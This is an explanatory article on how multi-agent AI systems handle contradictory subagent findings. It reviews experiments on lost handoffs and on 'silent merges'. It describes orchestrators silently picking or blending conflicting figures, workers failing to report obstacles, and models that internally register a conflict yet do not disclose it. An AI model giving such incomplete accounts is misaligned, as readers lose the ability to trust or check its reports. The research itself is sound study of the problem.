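# How orchestrating AI models handle contradictory findings from their subagents

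## What happens when an AI system's parallel workers disagree?

Many AI systems now divide a large task among several language models, the programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model, the orchestrator, splits the task into parts, gives each part to a worker, and writes a single answer from the workers' reports. Developers also call the orchestrator the lead, the coordinator or the main agent, and the workers subagents. This lets a system process more material than one model can hold at once. But two workers can report findings that cannot both be true, and the final answer may give one of them, or a mixture, with no sign that they conflicted.

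Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents, which write and edit software on a user's instructions, widely support the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic both build it into their products, according to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a test of such teams by the benchmarking company Vals AI. *Introducing the Agents API* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's agent products, Codex and ChatGPT for Work, have millions of users, and lists coordinating subagents among the things a useful agent needs.

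### How an orchestrator and its workers divide a task

A language model works from its context, the text available to it when it produces its next output. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the system has loaded. Much of the design of these systems follows from the limit on how much text the context can hold.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the steps in unusual detail. The system answers questions by searching the web and a user's own files. The orchestrator first makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the context at 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then assigns the parts to workers. Each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When Anthropic's workers had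 only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

The workers, typically three to five at a time, search in parallel, each with its own context. In the 2025 version, they could not coordinate with one another, and the orchestrator could not steer them while they ran. It waited for all of them to finish. Each worker then condensed its findings into a report for the orchestrator. This transfer of a report, usually a summary rather than the full record of the work, is called the handoff.

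Finally, the orchestrator synthesizes the workers' reports and decides whether it needs more research. If it does, it can start more workers. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the finished text to attach sources to the claims.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's account of the system describes no step for handling workers' reports that contradict each other. A model graded the system's answers on factual accuracy (whether claims match their sources), citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools, but not on how they handled contradictions. An answer that gave only one of two conflicting figures, and cited it correctly, could score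 well on all five criteria.

Current developer products work similarly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a worker normally starts with a fresh context. According to the product's documentation, *Create custom subagents*, the worker receives a task description and some standing instructions, but not the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. It returns only a summary. Workers can also start their own workers, down to five levels, so a figure from the lowest level may pass through five summaries before it reaches the main agent. Before the main agent reads a report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates instructions or mentions permission settings, but the scan does not compare reports with one another.

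Codex, OpenAI's counterpart, waits for all the requested results and then returns one consolidated response, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. A companion page on concepts explains that summaries are useful because search results, logs and exploratory notes bury useful information ("context pollution"), and a model's performance falls as its context fills with less relevant detail ("context rot"). The same page warns that parallel agents can create conflicts, but this refers to simultaneous code edits, not incompatible findings. In a newer guide to its Agents API, OpenAI recommends workers for independent tasks such as reviewing separate documents. The guide's sample prompt instructs the orchestrator to combine two reports and not to invent missing details, but includes no instruction for details that clash.

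Each handoff between agents loses some information, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, citing Anthropic's advice to its business customers. Some developers would rather have workers share their full records than summaries. Anthropic's advice, published as *Building agents* (2026), is to merge many subagents back into one, because a single agent frequently gave better results in Anthropic's comparisons across several companies.

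Recent tests on programming tasks also found modest gains. Vals AI had two models build 50 web applications, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a gain of about 1 to 5 percentage points at up to 3.8 times the cost. Anthropic still recommends subagents where several tasks must run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can then discard. Reading many documents is one such case, and workers doing it are likely to find figures that contradict each other.

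### Two revenue figures for one company

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a company called CorpX. Two workers read files that give different revenue for the 2025 financial year. Suppose a buyer is examining CorpX before a purchase. Worker A finds revenue of $412 million in the annual report, while Worker B finds $437 million in a presentation to the company's lenders.

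Each of these is a claim, meaning one checkable statement in a report, such as a figure, a date or a diagnosis. A claim's provenance is the record of which source and which worker it came from. For the first figure, that is the annual report and worker A, ideally with a page number. Two claims contradict each other when they concern the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense, and cannot both be true.

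Many pairs of findings that look contradictory are compatible. CorpX's financial year may end in June, so that one worker has revenue for the year to June 2025 and the other has it for the calendar year. The lenders' presentation may define revenue more broadly and include a subsidiary that the annual report leaves out. The figures $412 million and €380 million could be the same sum in two currencies, and $0.4 billion is $412 million rounded. Anyone counting contradictions has to rule out such cases first. When Zhang and colleagues planted conflicting numbers in sets of legal documents, they recorded the equivalent ways of writing each value.

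An orchestrator often has less information than the worker did. If worker B found "revenue for calendar year 2025, including the subsidiary" and wrote "2025 revenue: $437 million", it left out the words that would have explained why its figure differs from another worker's. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) describes the general case, in which one agent's summary omits distinctions that another agent needs, and the receiving agent ends up with text that is well formed but distorted in meaning. The orchestrator may then treat two compatible figures as a conflict, or it may attribute a real conflict to a difference in definitions that nobody has checked.

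Agreement between workers doesn't prove that their findings are correct. By default, Claude Code runs a custom worker on the same model as the main conversation, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors. If two workers misread a table in the same way, their reports will match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### Five possible outcomes

Suppose the two figures for CorpX do contradict each other, because they cover the same year and use the same definition. The system can reach a final answer in five ways.

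1. The orchestrator never receives both claims. Worker B reads the $437 million but leaves it out of its summary, perhaps because its task was to describe the company's debts. The orchestrator has one figure and repeats it.
2. The orchestrator receives both claims and misses the conflict. One figure stands in a report on sales and the other in a report on loans, and the orchestrator never compares them.
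3. The orchestrator picks or blends silently. It prints $412 million and drops the rest, or it writes "roughly $425 million", a figure that appears in neither document.
4. The orchestrator resolves the conflict and says so. It goes back to the files, finds that the lenders' presentation used a forecast from before the year had closed, gives $412 million, and mentions the other figure and the reason for rejecting it.
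5. The orchestrator reports the conflict as open. It gives both figures with their sources and states that the documents do not settle which is right.

A silent merge is a final answer that picks or blends contradictory claims without telling the reader that they conflicted. The term applies whether the cause was a lost summary, a missed comparison or a deliberate choice. In each case, the system as a whole had found both figures, but the reader got one, with no sign that another existed. Sometimes an orchestrator misses the conflict and prints both figures, pages apart and without comment. That answer contradicts itself, but it isn't a silent merge, because both figures are there and a careful reader has a chance of catching the contradiction.

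This can happen even when no worker makes a mistake. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a worker can summarise its documents accurately and still omit the one claim that would have exposed a conflict with another worker's findings. The $437 million figure looks unremarkable to worker B because it matters only when compared with a figure that worker B has never read.

To repair the system, a developer needs to know where the second figure was lost. Better instructions to the orchestrator cannot recover a figure that never reached it, and a fuller summary from worker B is of little use if the orchestrator then drops the figure. The final answer does not show which of these happened, so the developer has to check the workers' own records. Claude Code keeps each worker's transcript in a separate file, by default for 30 days, and OpenAI's Agents API lets developers inspect each subagent's history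 after the run. Citations are of limited help because a citation agent can attach a source only to a claim that made it into the text.

The orchestrator produces the single figure by selection, adopting one worker's answer whole, and the blended figure by synthesis, writing a new answer from all of them. It can do either with or without disclosing it. Synthesis can also produce a number that can't be traced to any source. The disagreement is even harder to spot in a range such as "$410 to $440 million", which reads like ordinary imprecision even though two documents gave different exact figures.

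Surfacing a conflict means stating in the output that findings conflict, what each one is, and where each comes from. An orchestrator can surface a conflict and still commit to one figure, and the reader then has enough information to object if its reason turns out to be bad. It can also abstain, which means declining to give a single answer because the evidence does not settle the question. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a successful report has to flag the discrepancy, state that someone needs to reconcile the figures, and get the numerical comparison right.

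### What researchers have tested, and how often workers disagree

There is little evidence from true orchestrator-worker systems. Zhang and colleagues ran three models through the developer kits for Codex and Claude Code and found the largest loss of conflicting claims at the handoff. Much other research concerns debate, in which several models of equal standing read and answer one another, or a single model that receives conflicting passages together. Parallel workers, unlike models in a debate, usually do not read each other's answers, and studies that give one model both passages cannot show how a summary loses one of them.

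Nobody has published a sound estimate of how often workers in deployed systems contradict each other. The percentages that circulate on blogs come without data that can be traced to actual runs. The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues can't provide an estimate because they planted its 73 conflicts, spread across 11 document-review tasks. Their results concern what happens to a contradiction once it exists. Estimating the natural rate would require a sample of real tasks, the workers' full records for each, and someone to separate real contradictions from differences of date, definition, unit and rounding. The rate would also vary greatly by task. Three workers reading the files of one company in the middle of a sale may disagree far more often than three who each look up the board members of a different company.

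## Where in the system does a contradiction get lost?

A contradiction can disappear at any point between the source files and the final answer. To find out where, Zhang and colleagues planted pairs of conflicting figures in legal documents, then recorded which figures the workers read, which ones the workers passed on, and which conflicts the final report mentioned. When the system had to delegate, its workers read both figures in 301 of 438 cases. The orchestrator received both in 107 cases, and the final report flagged the conflict in 58.

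### Planting a conflict and tracing it

The documents come from Harvey LAB, a public set of long legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. In the 11 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent reviews a directory of documents, as a lawyer would before a company is sold, and writes a report on the warning signs. To create each of the 73 conflicts, the team picked a number that recurs across the documents and changed it in some folders but not others. Each task contains five to seven conflicts. The agents got the ordinary task instructions and no hint that anyone had edited the files.

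The team compared three policies. With no delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report alone. With optional delegation, the orchestrator could read documents itself, create workers, and give several of them the same documents. With required delegation, each worker read its own part of the documents, and the orchestrator could not open any of them, so it wrote the report from what the workers sent.

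Each policy ran twice on every task with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Counting each conflict once per run gives 146 observations per model and policy, or 438 per policy across the three models. The policies had the same budget for each task, so a team of workers could not do better just by having a larger budget.

To follow the figures, the team used a measure called Pair Recall, the share of conflicts for which both claims are present at a given stage. There are four stages:

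1. Source reads: the text that search and file-reading tools returned to the agents.
2. Worker reports: the messages that workers sent.
3. Orchestrator's evidence: what the orchestrator received from workers, plus anything it was free to read itself.
4. Final report: the document that the system submitted for grading.

In symbols, Pair Recall at stage t is

R(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[{Aᵢ, Bᵢ} ⊆ Eᵢ(t)]

where N is the number of observations, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two figures in conflict i, and Eᵢ(t) is the set of those figures found at stage t. The bracket counts as 1 if both figures are in the set and 0 otherwise. A pair counts even if two different workers hold one figure each.

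A report can contain both figures without mentioning that they conflict, so another model, Claude Sonnet 5, separately judged whether the report flagged each conflict and compared the figures accurately.

### From 438 conflicts to 58

The table gives the results from Zhang and colleagues as shares of the 438 observations under each policy.

| | No delegation | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
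|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both claims | no workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Orchestrator had both claims | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both claims | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the workers together read both conflicting claims in 301 cases, compared with 220 for the single agent. But the final reports flagged fewer conflicts, 58 compared with the single agent's 71.

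Under required delegation, the system missed 380 conflicts. In 137 of them, the workers never read both claims. In another 194, about half of the total, the workers read both claims but did not pass both on to the orchestrator. In the remaining 49, the orchestrator received both claims but did not flag the conflict. The figures for the workers' reports and the orchestrator's evidence are identical, so nothing was lost in transmission and the workers must have left the claims out when they wrote their reports.

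The single agent also missed most conflicts, although it had no handoffs where they could get lost. It flagged about a third of the 220 cases in which it read both claims. Pair Recall counts everything an agent reads over a whole run, so the two claims may never have been in the agent's context at the same time.

The two GPT models each flagged conflicts 5.5 percentage points less often when they had to delegate, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged them 2.1 points more often. Working alone, Haiku had read both claims in only 21.2% of cases, and its workers raised that to 65.8%. The extra reading slightly more than made up for the losses at the handoff.

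Every model had its highest detection rate when delegation was optional, but some models delegated more often than others. Haiku created workers in all 22 of its runs, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% alone to 30.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna created workers in 9 runs and GPT-6 Luna in 10, and for each model the workers' reports contained both claims in only 1 of 146 cases. The GPT orchestrators were mostly reading the documents themselves, so the result supports letting an orchestrator see the sources more than it supports delegation. It is unclear why GPT-5.6 Luna flagged more conflicts when delegation was optional (23.3%) than when it worked alone (15.8%), since it read slightly fewer pairs when delegation was optional.

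The required policy forces the system to delegate, divides the files among workers and bars the orchestrator from the sources, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the three changes. All three models are small, every conflict is numerical, and each model ran only twice. The 438 observations come from the same 73 conflicts in 11 tasks, so they are not independent. The gap in detection between required delegation and no delegation is 13 conflicts, and a different set of tasks could plausibly reverse it. The evidence for loss at the handoff is stronger, because more than half of the pairs disappeared there with every model.

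### When two workers each deliver one figure

The orchestrator often failed to flag a contradiction even when it had received both claims. This happened with both claims in hand in 49 of 107 cases. In 72 of the 107, a single contributor had supplied both claims, and the orchestrator's report flagged 52 of these conflicts (72.2%). In the other 35, the claims came from different contributors, and the report flagged 6 (17.1%). In total, the system detected 58 of 438 conflicts (13.2%), and a single contributor had reported both claims in 52 of those 58.

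An orchestrator may be poor at comparing figures across separate reports. Alternatively, a worker that reports both figures may also point out that they differ, so the orchestrator only has to repeat the warning. In that case, the 72.2% would partly measure how well workers detect conflicts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

There is some evidence that the split itself matters. The single agent flagged 33.3% of conflicts on the same 72 cases and 28.6% on the same 35 split cases. If the split pairs were inherently much harder to spot, it should have done much worse on them. Still, 35 is a small number, and the agents' own reading and reporting determined which group each case fell into. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which researchers supply identical evidence and vary only which agent receives it.

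The pattern also appears when the cases are grouped by who read the documents. In the 111 cases where one worker read both claims, required delegation scored 34.2%, compared with 22.5% for the single agent. In the 190 cases where no worker read both, it scored 10.0%, compared with the single agent's 18.9%. For CorpX, the company with two revenue figures, whether the contradiction gets lost may depend heavily on whether the orchestrator gives the annual report and the lenders' presentation to the same worker.

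Debates among peer models also fail after the models have received the relevant information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates in which models had read one another's answers, and found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of them. In one such failure, a group receives a correction or new evidence but does not change its answer. Because the models had read one another's answers, a lost summary cannot be the main explanation.

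### Why a worker leaves out the figure that matters

Workers in the legal tasks look for warning signs. A revenue figure that matches everything else in a worker's own folder is not a warning sign, so a careful worker can reasonably leave it out, as worker B does in the CorpX example.

The omission rates partly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that workers left out at least one of the two claims in 73.2% of cases when the claims were in different workers' files, and in 50.5% when one worker had read both. Separation made omission more common, but not knowing what was in another worker's files cannot explain the omissions by workers who had read both claims.

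*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied the same difficulty in agents that work one after another. In 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain of eight agents, and between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost when agents had only the notes.

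The writers were leaving out observations whose importance would only become clear with later evidence. The length limit was not the main problem, since the designers had fitted the rules of every world into 300 characters. When each writer could reread the record of all earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Asking writers to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. A parallel worker has a similar problem, but the evidence it lacks is in another worker's context.

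Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s with tasks called hidden profiles. Everyone in the group knows some of the same facts, which favour a wrong choice, and each member also knows a fact that the others don't. The group can find the right choice only by pooling these separate facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models that discuss a decision as equals.

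In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One knows that the river is just below the level of a bridge. Another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The river level is alarming only to someone who also knows about the release, and neither agent knows that the other lacks its information.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. To find out whether the groups failed at sharing facts or at combining them, Li and colleagues made every agent post everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing agents to share everything was much less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% on three tasks that way. Larger groups also gained less from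 discussion, which added about 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven.

The HiddenBench agents could question one another over several rounds, which parallel workers usually cannot do. But the benchmark's facts are easy to combine once they are shared. The emergency task has eleven short statements and three options. An orchestrator writing a legal report has long texts from several workers and is not asked to compare two revenue figures. This may be why models nearly solved HiddenBench when they had all the facts, while the orchestrators in the legal study flagged only 6 of the 35 split pairs that reached them. The HiddenBench models are also at least a generation older.

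Workers with separate contexts can still detect a contradiction if they can look up each other's findings. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that write messages to a shared, searchable store. In one case, four agents audited software documentation. According to one passage, an installer had shrunk files from 960 MB to 400 MB, but an altered passage gave 720 MB. One agent recorded the first figure at step 2. At step 218, another agent read the altered passage, searched the store, and got the old message as its top result. Three of the four final answers listed the contradiction, and a single agent missed it. This one illustrative case doesn't establish a success rate, but isolated workers could not have made the comparison.

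### What a summary keeps and what it drops

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan et al., 2025) treats the model that writes a summary as a noisy channel, information theory's term for a link whose output may differ from its input. A second model then answers from the summary without seeing the source text. If the summary omits a figure, even a very capable second model can only guess it.

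The quality of the channel can be expressed as mutual information, the amount that the summary reveals about its source:

I(X; Z) = E[log (p(z|x) / p(z))]

Here p(z|x) is the probability of producing summary z from source x, p(z) is that probability averaged over all sources, and E is the average over sources and summaries. "The company reported solid revenue" carries almost no information because it could summarise thousands of documents and is about equally probable for each. "Revenue for 2025 was $437 million, according to the lenders' presentation" carries a lot of information because it is far more probable for one source than for the others.

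In tests by He and colleagues, enlarging the summarising model improved accuracy more than enlarging the model that read its summaries. On questions about patient records, moving from a summariser with about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 7 billion improved accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by 12%. Nearly two thirds of the failed summaries omitted information, with 33.3% containing no answer and 30.4% lacking details needed for the answer. The other 36.3% contained a wrong answer. The models were small and are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current systems.

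Workers with contradictory findings have a harder task than these summarisers, which were given the question their summaries had to answer. Worker B is not told that its revenue figure will be compared with another. Mutual information also gives no special weight to details that become important because of another worker's findings, so a summary could score well and still omit the $437 million.

A handoff may preserve a figure but lose the words that qualify it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in 36 invented office scenarios, such as scheduling and customer support. Their main concern was privacy. They tracked facts the next agent needed, such as times and names, and short phrases that limited how to use or read a fact, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". They scored survival from 0 (everything was lost) to 1 (everything survived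 word for word).

In summaries limited to 25 words, GPT-5-mini scored 0.997 for facts and 0.690 for the limiting phrases, and the open model Qwen3-32B scored 0.977 and 0.557. Across three models, the summaries completely omitted between 25% and 39% of the phrases but none of the needed facts. Relabelling the phrases as instructions instead of context sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the score, by about 0.07 at most.

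When figures contradict each other, a phrase like "forecast, not confirmed" may be the best clue to which is right. However, the scores from Wang and colleagues combine several kinds of phrase, and their 25-word limit is much stricter than most workers face. With a 40-word limit, GPT-5-mini kept far more of these phrases, scoring 0.919.

Repeated handoffs, such as those in systems where workers start their own workers, can make this worse. In a test with three handoffs, where each agent recalled only part of the previous one's output, GPT-5-mini's score for limiting phrases fell by a further 0.38 between the first handoff and the third. When agents received the previous output in full, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports a more extreme result for rules that block an action. Compression over several handoffs left 97.2% of these rules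 inactive by dropping or weakening them. For example, a missing authorisation became an optional check.

### Losses before a worker has read both claims

In 137 of the 438 required-delegation cases, the workers had not read both figures, so better reports could not have preserved the contradiction. Sometimes a worker doesn't open the right file. The software around the model can also remove text before it reaches the model.

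In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) report that their own system, which diagnoses faults from logs of a computer's activity, cut long tool results at a fixed length before passing them to the model. This removed the endings of 3,827 of 11,189 results. Among the results that were cut, a list near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but a list further on reached it in 4.7%. The largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window, so both lists would have fit easily.

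In a separate set of runs with 554 workers, about half stopped because they reached their step limit, and 98 passed nothing to the next stage, which treated them as having found nothing. An orchestrator that makes the same mistake will treat a missing report as a sign that there is no conflict.

How the cuts affect answers depends on whether the agent can find the information elsewhere. In a controlled test, Sehgal and colleagues found that the cuts raised tool calls by 28% to 43% but did not lower accuracy, because the agent found the same culprit in other tables. An agent could not recover a contradicting figure this way if it appeared in only one document.

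Errors can also start with the orchestrator's instructions. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested a true orchestrator-worker system on web searches for simple facts, such as publication years and economic growth rates. The orchestrator saw only the workers' final answers. For facts more recent than the models' training data, a single agent answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate.

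One cause was that orchestrators added false details to the tasks they assigned. One orchestrator, asked for the publication year of the book *The Calamity Club*, assigned its worker to find the release year of a film with that title. A worker with such an assignment can return an accurate fact about the wrong thing. If another worker has looked up the book, their findings will seem to contradict each other even though they are about different things.

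Workers also failed to mention obstacles. One worker could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report the problem, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block. When Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report such failures, the gains were limited.

### Why general studies of failure rarely record this loss

Withheld information looks rare in MAST, the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses MAST to sort the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types. Withholding information made up 0.85% of the failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.90%.

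These results seem to conflict with a handoff that loses nearly two thirds of the pairs workers read, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues knew in advance which figures should have reached the orchestrator. Someone labelling an ordinary run has no such list. To notice an omitted figure, they would have to find it in the worker's source files and recognise that it contradicts something in another worker's files.

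How often agents withhold information also depends on the tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST labels to conversations from HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. A model acting as judge found withheld information in 18.5% of the conversations. This rate is not directly comparable to the 0.85% from MAST, which is a share of failures. Still, withholding was a common problem in these conversations and a minor one in the runs behind MAST.

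## Why does a model that has read both claims report only one?

In the legal experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the orchestrator often failed to flag a conflict even when it had received both figures. Most research on the causes tests single models that read conflicting passages, or research agents that search and write a report, rather than orchestrators. Because no claim can be lost in a handoff between agents, these experiments come closer to showing what a model does with conflicting text in its context.

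### One answer from two passages

Conflicting sources are common on the web. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a finding that Google searches returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 questions based on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had marked. Each question comes with two passages that give different answers. For example, three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse according to one passage, and two according to the other. On a hand-graded sample, five models answered 83% to 98% of questions correctly when given only one passage. When given both passages and a plain instruction, they presented the two versions as contradictory, without favouring either, in 2.1% to 10.4% of answers. In another 81% to 94%, they gave one version, or gave both and preferred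 one.

An answer that disclosed the contradiction and then argued for one side counted as only partly correct, so the results overstate how often the models failed to mention one. Instructions to watch for contradictions raised the best score from 10.4% to 43.8%. Most of this gain came from explicit contradictions. Where the model had to subtract one number from another or draw some other inference first, its score rose only from 5.9% to 17.6%. All five models are several generations old.

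Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a newer and larger dataset, ContextConflict, in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. It has 5,781 samples of six types. Three types have a correct answer, and the score is the share of answers that match it. The other three call for a summary that draws on all the sources, and the score measures how unevenly the summary does so, from 0 (perfectly even) to 100.

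| Type of conflict | How the sources differ | Best result among seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Each is true of a different time | 68.0% correct (GPT-5) |
| Misinformation | Some are false | 61.5% correct (GPT-5) |
| Inferential | They lead to different conclusions | 44.3% correct (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Ambiguity | They describe different things with one name | Unevenness of 20.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
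| Granularity | They give different levels of detail | Unevenness of 20.2 (GPT-5) |
| Perspective | They take opposing views | Unevenness of 29.8 (GPT-5) |

Several of these types, such as temporal and granularity conflicts, are not strictly contradictions. The misinformation cases most resemble the two CorpX figures. Even there, accuracy measures whether the model chose the right answer, so a model that did would get full marks even if it never mentioned the false source. In some inferential cases, however, the correct answer is "uncertain", because the evidence supports conflicting conclusions.

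These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at choosing which claim to report. But a reader who sees only the chosen claim still wouldn't know that the model had found a conflicting one.

### Which source comes first

To measure how evenly a summary uses its sources, Yang and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A small separate model calculates how probable the finished summary is when it has all the sources, some of them, or none. A source earns credit to the extent that adding it makes the summary more probable:

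φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n · C(n−1, |S|)]

Here n is the number of sources, and the sum runs over every set S of sources that leaves out source i. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S, and v(S) is the summary's average log-probability per token when the small model has only the sources in S. The team sets negative credits to zero, converts the rest into shares that add up to 1, and measures how unequal they are.

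With two sources, the result is the larger share minus the smaller. If CorpX's annual report accounts for 80% of a summary and the lenders' presentation for 20%, the unevenness is 60. The measure agrees only moderately with human raters, about as well as they agree with each other. It also doesn't detect whether a summary leaves out the conflict. A summary that invents a figure halfway between those in its sources could score as balanced, and one that discloses the conflict but spends most of its length on one source could score badly.

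All seven models in the study favoured earlier sources. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, the first source accounted for 69.0% of the summary in ambiguity cases. These cases have about three sources on average, so an even share would be roughly a third. The first source's share was 38.4% in granularity cases and 35.0% in perspective cases, where an even share would be around a fifth.

Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the sources to test whether the first ones were favored simply because they were better. "Evidence 1" still accounted for 59.0% in ambiguity cases, which they attribute to a preference for the first position. The result supports that interpretation only if "Evidence 1" means the source in first place after shuffling, not the one that started there, and the paper does not make clear which it means. They also found that the model's internal state after reading all the sources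 was closest to its state after reading the first one alone. Shifting that state away from the first source made summaries more even.

In another experiment, the later source had the advantage. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, studied agents that receive conflicting instructions from a memory of the user's habits and preferences and from a "skill", a file in which a developer sets out how to do a task. In one scenario, the memory records that the user deploys software to an old server address, while the skill requires a new one. The user then asks the agent to start the deployment, without mentioning either address.

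Pandey ran 52 such scenarios on three models and reversed the order of the two blocks. In conflicts over facts and procedures, all three models followed the skill more often when it was closer to the user's request. The six increases, one for each model and conflict type, ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points. If order made no difference, six shifts in the same direction would occur about once in 32 tries. But in conflicts over the format of the answer, two models followed the skill less often when it was closer to the request, and the third showed no change.

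Order can therefore affect which claim a model picks, but the direction of the effect depends on the task. None of these experiments changed the order in which an orchestrator receives its workers' reports. A developer could easily test this by giving the orchestrator the same reports in both orders and checking whether the final figure changes.

### Internal signals that the answer doesn't mention

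Several results suggest that a model sometimes reports only one claim even when it has connected the two. In other cases, it may never connect them.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of responses. But when given an ordinary task under the same roles, they mentioned no tension in 50% of responses, and stated in only 7% that the roles could not both be satisfied. Even among responses that looked like compromises, 35% leaned towards one role.

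Asking about compatibility draws attention to the conflict, so the models may have recognised it only because they were asked. Conflicting roles also differ from conflicting facts, since a writer can legitimately balance two styles but not two revenue figures for the same year. Still, the models recognised these conflicts when asked, which rules out a general inability to do so.

Researchers can also look for a conflict inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Yang and colleagues made a consistent version of each conflicting set of sources. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes only the activations from one layer, to tell the two versions apart. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random conflicting example above a random consistent one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.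 For most types of conflict, the score passed 0.85 in the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and a second model showed a similar pattern.

However, the two versions differed in more than the conflict. Yang and colleagues usually made the consistent version by removing the conflicting sources, so it was often shorter and had fewer items. In some cases, the removed text was also the part that GPT-5 had written. A probe could use any of these differences to tell the versions apart. The probe's performance also fell to around chance on news articles that conflict through emphasis and selection, without directly contradictory sentences.

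Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, used better controls, but on very small models. They gave Qwen 0.8B questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. They compared the activations behind answers from each document and found a direction that almost perfectly indicated which document the model was using. A related signal was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed, including when the second document paraphrased the first, so document length alone cannot explain the difference.

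They then changed the activations to see whether the answers would change. On a balanced set of questions, the model used the second document 51.5% of the time. Pushing the activations in one direction raised this to 74.7%, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%. A random push of the same kind had almost no effect, so this direction influences the choice as well as reflecting it.

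Whether the model disclosed the conflict depended on a different, weaker signal, which appeared in a later layer before the model wrote the first word of its answer. In one example, different documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989. Although the model was instructed to describe any disagreement before answering, it answered 1989 without mentioning 1996. Across 1,500 questions with this kind of instruction, it disclosed the conflict in 35.3% of answers. A model could therefore become better at choosing between sources without becoming more likely to disclose a conflict.

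None of this shows that a model intends to hide anything. A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information when it writes, let alone that it has judged that the sources conflict and decided not to say so. Even the interventions by Assefa and Cho show only that certain activations influence the choice of document and the chance of disclosure.

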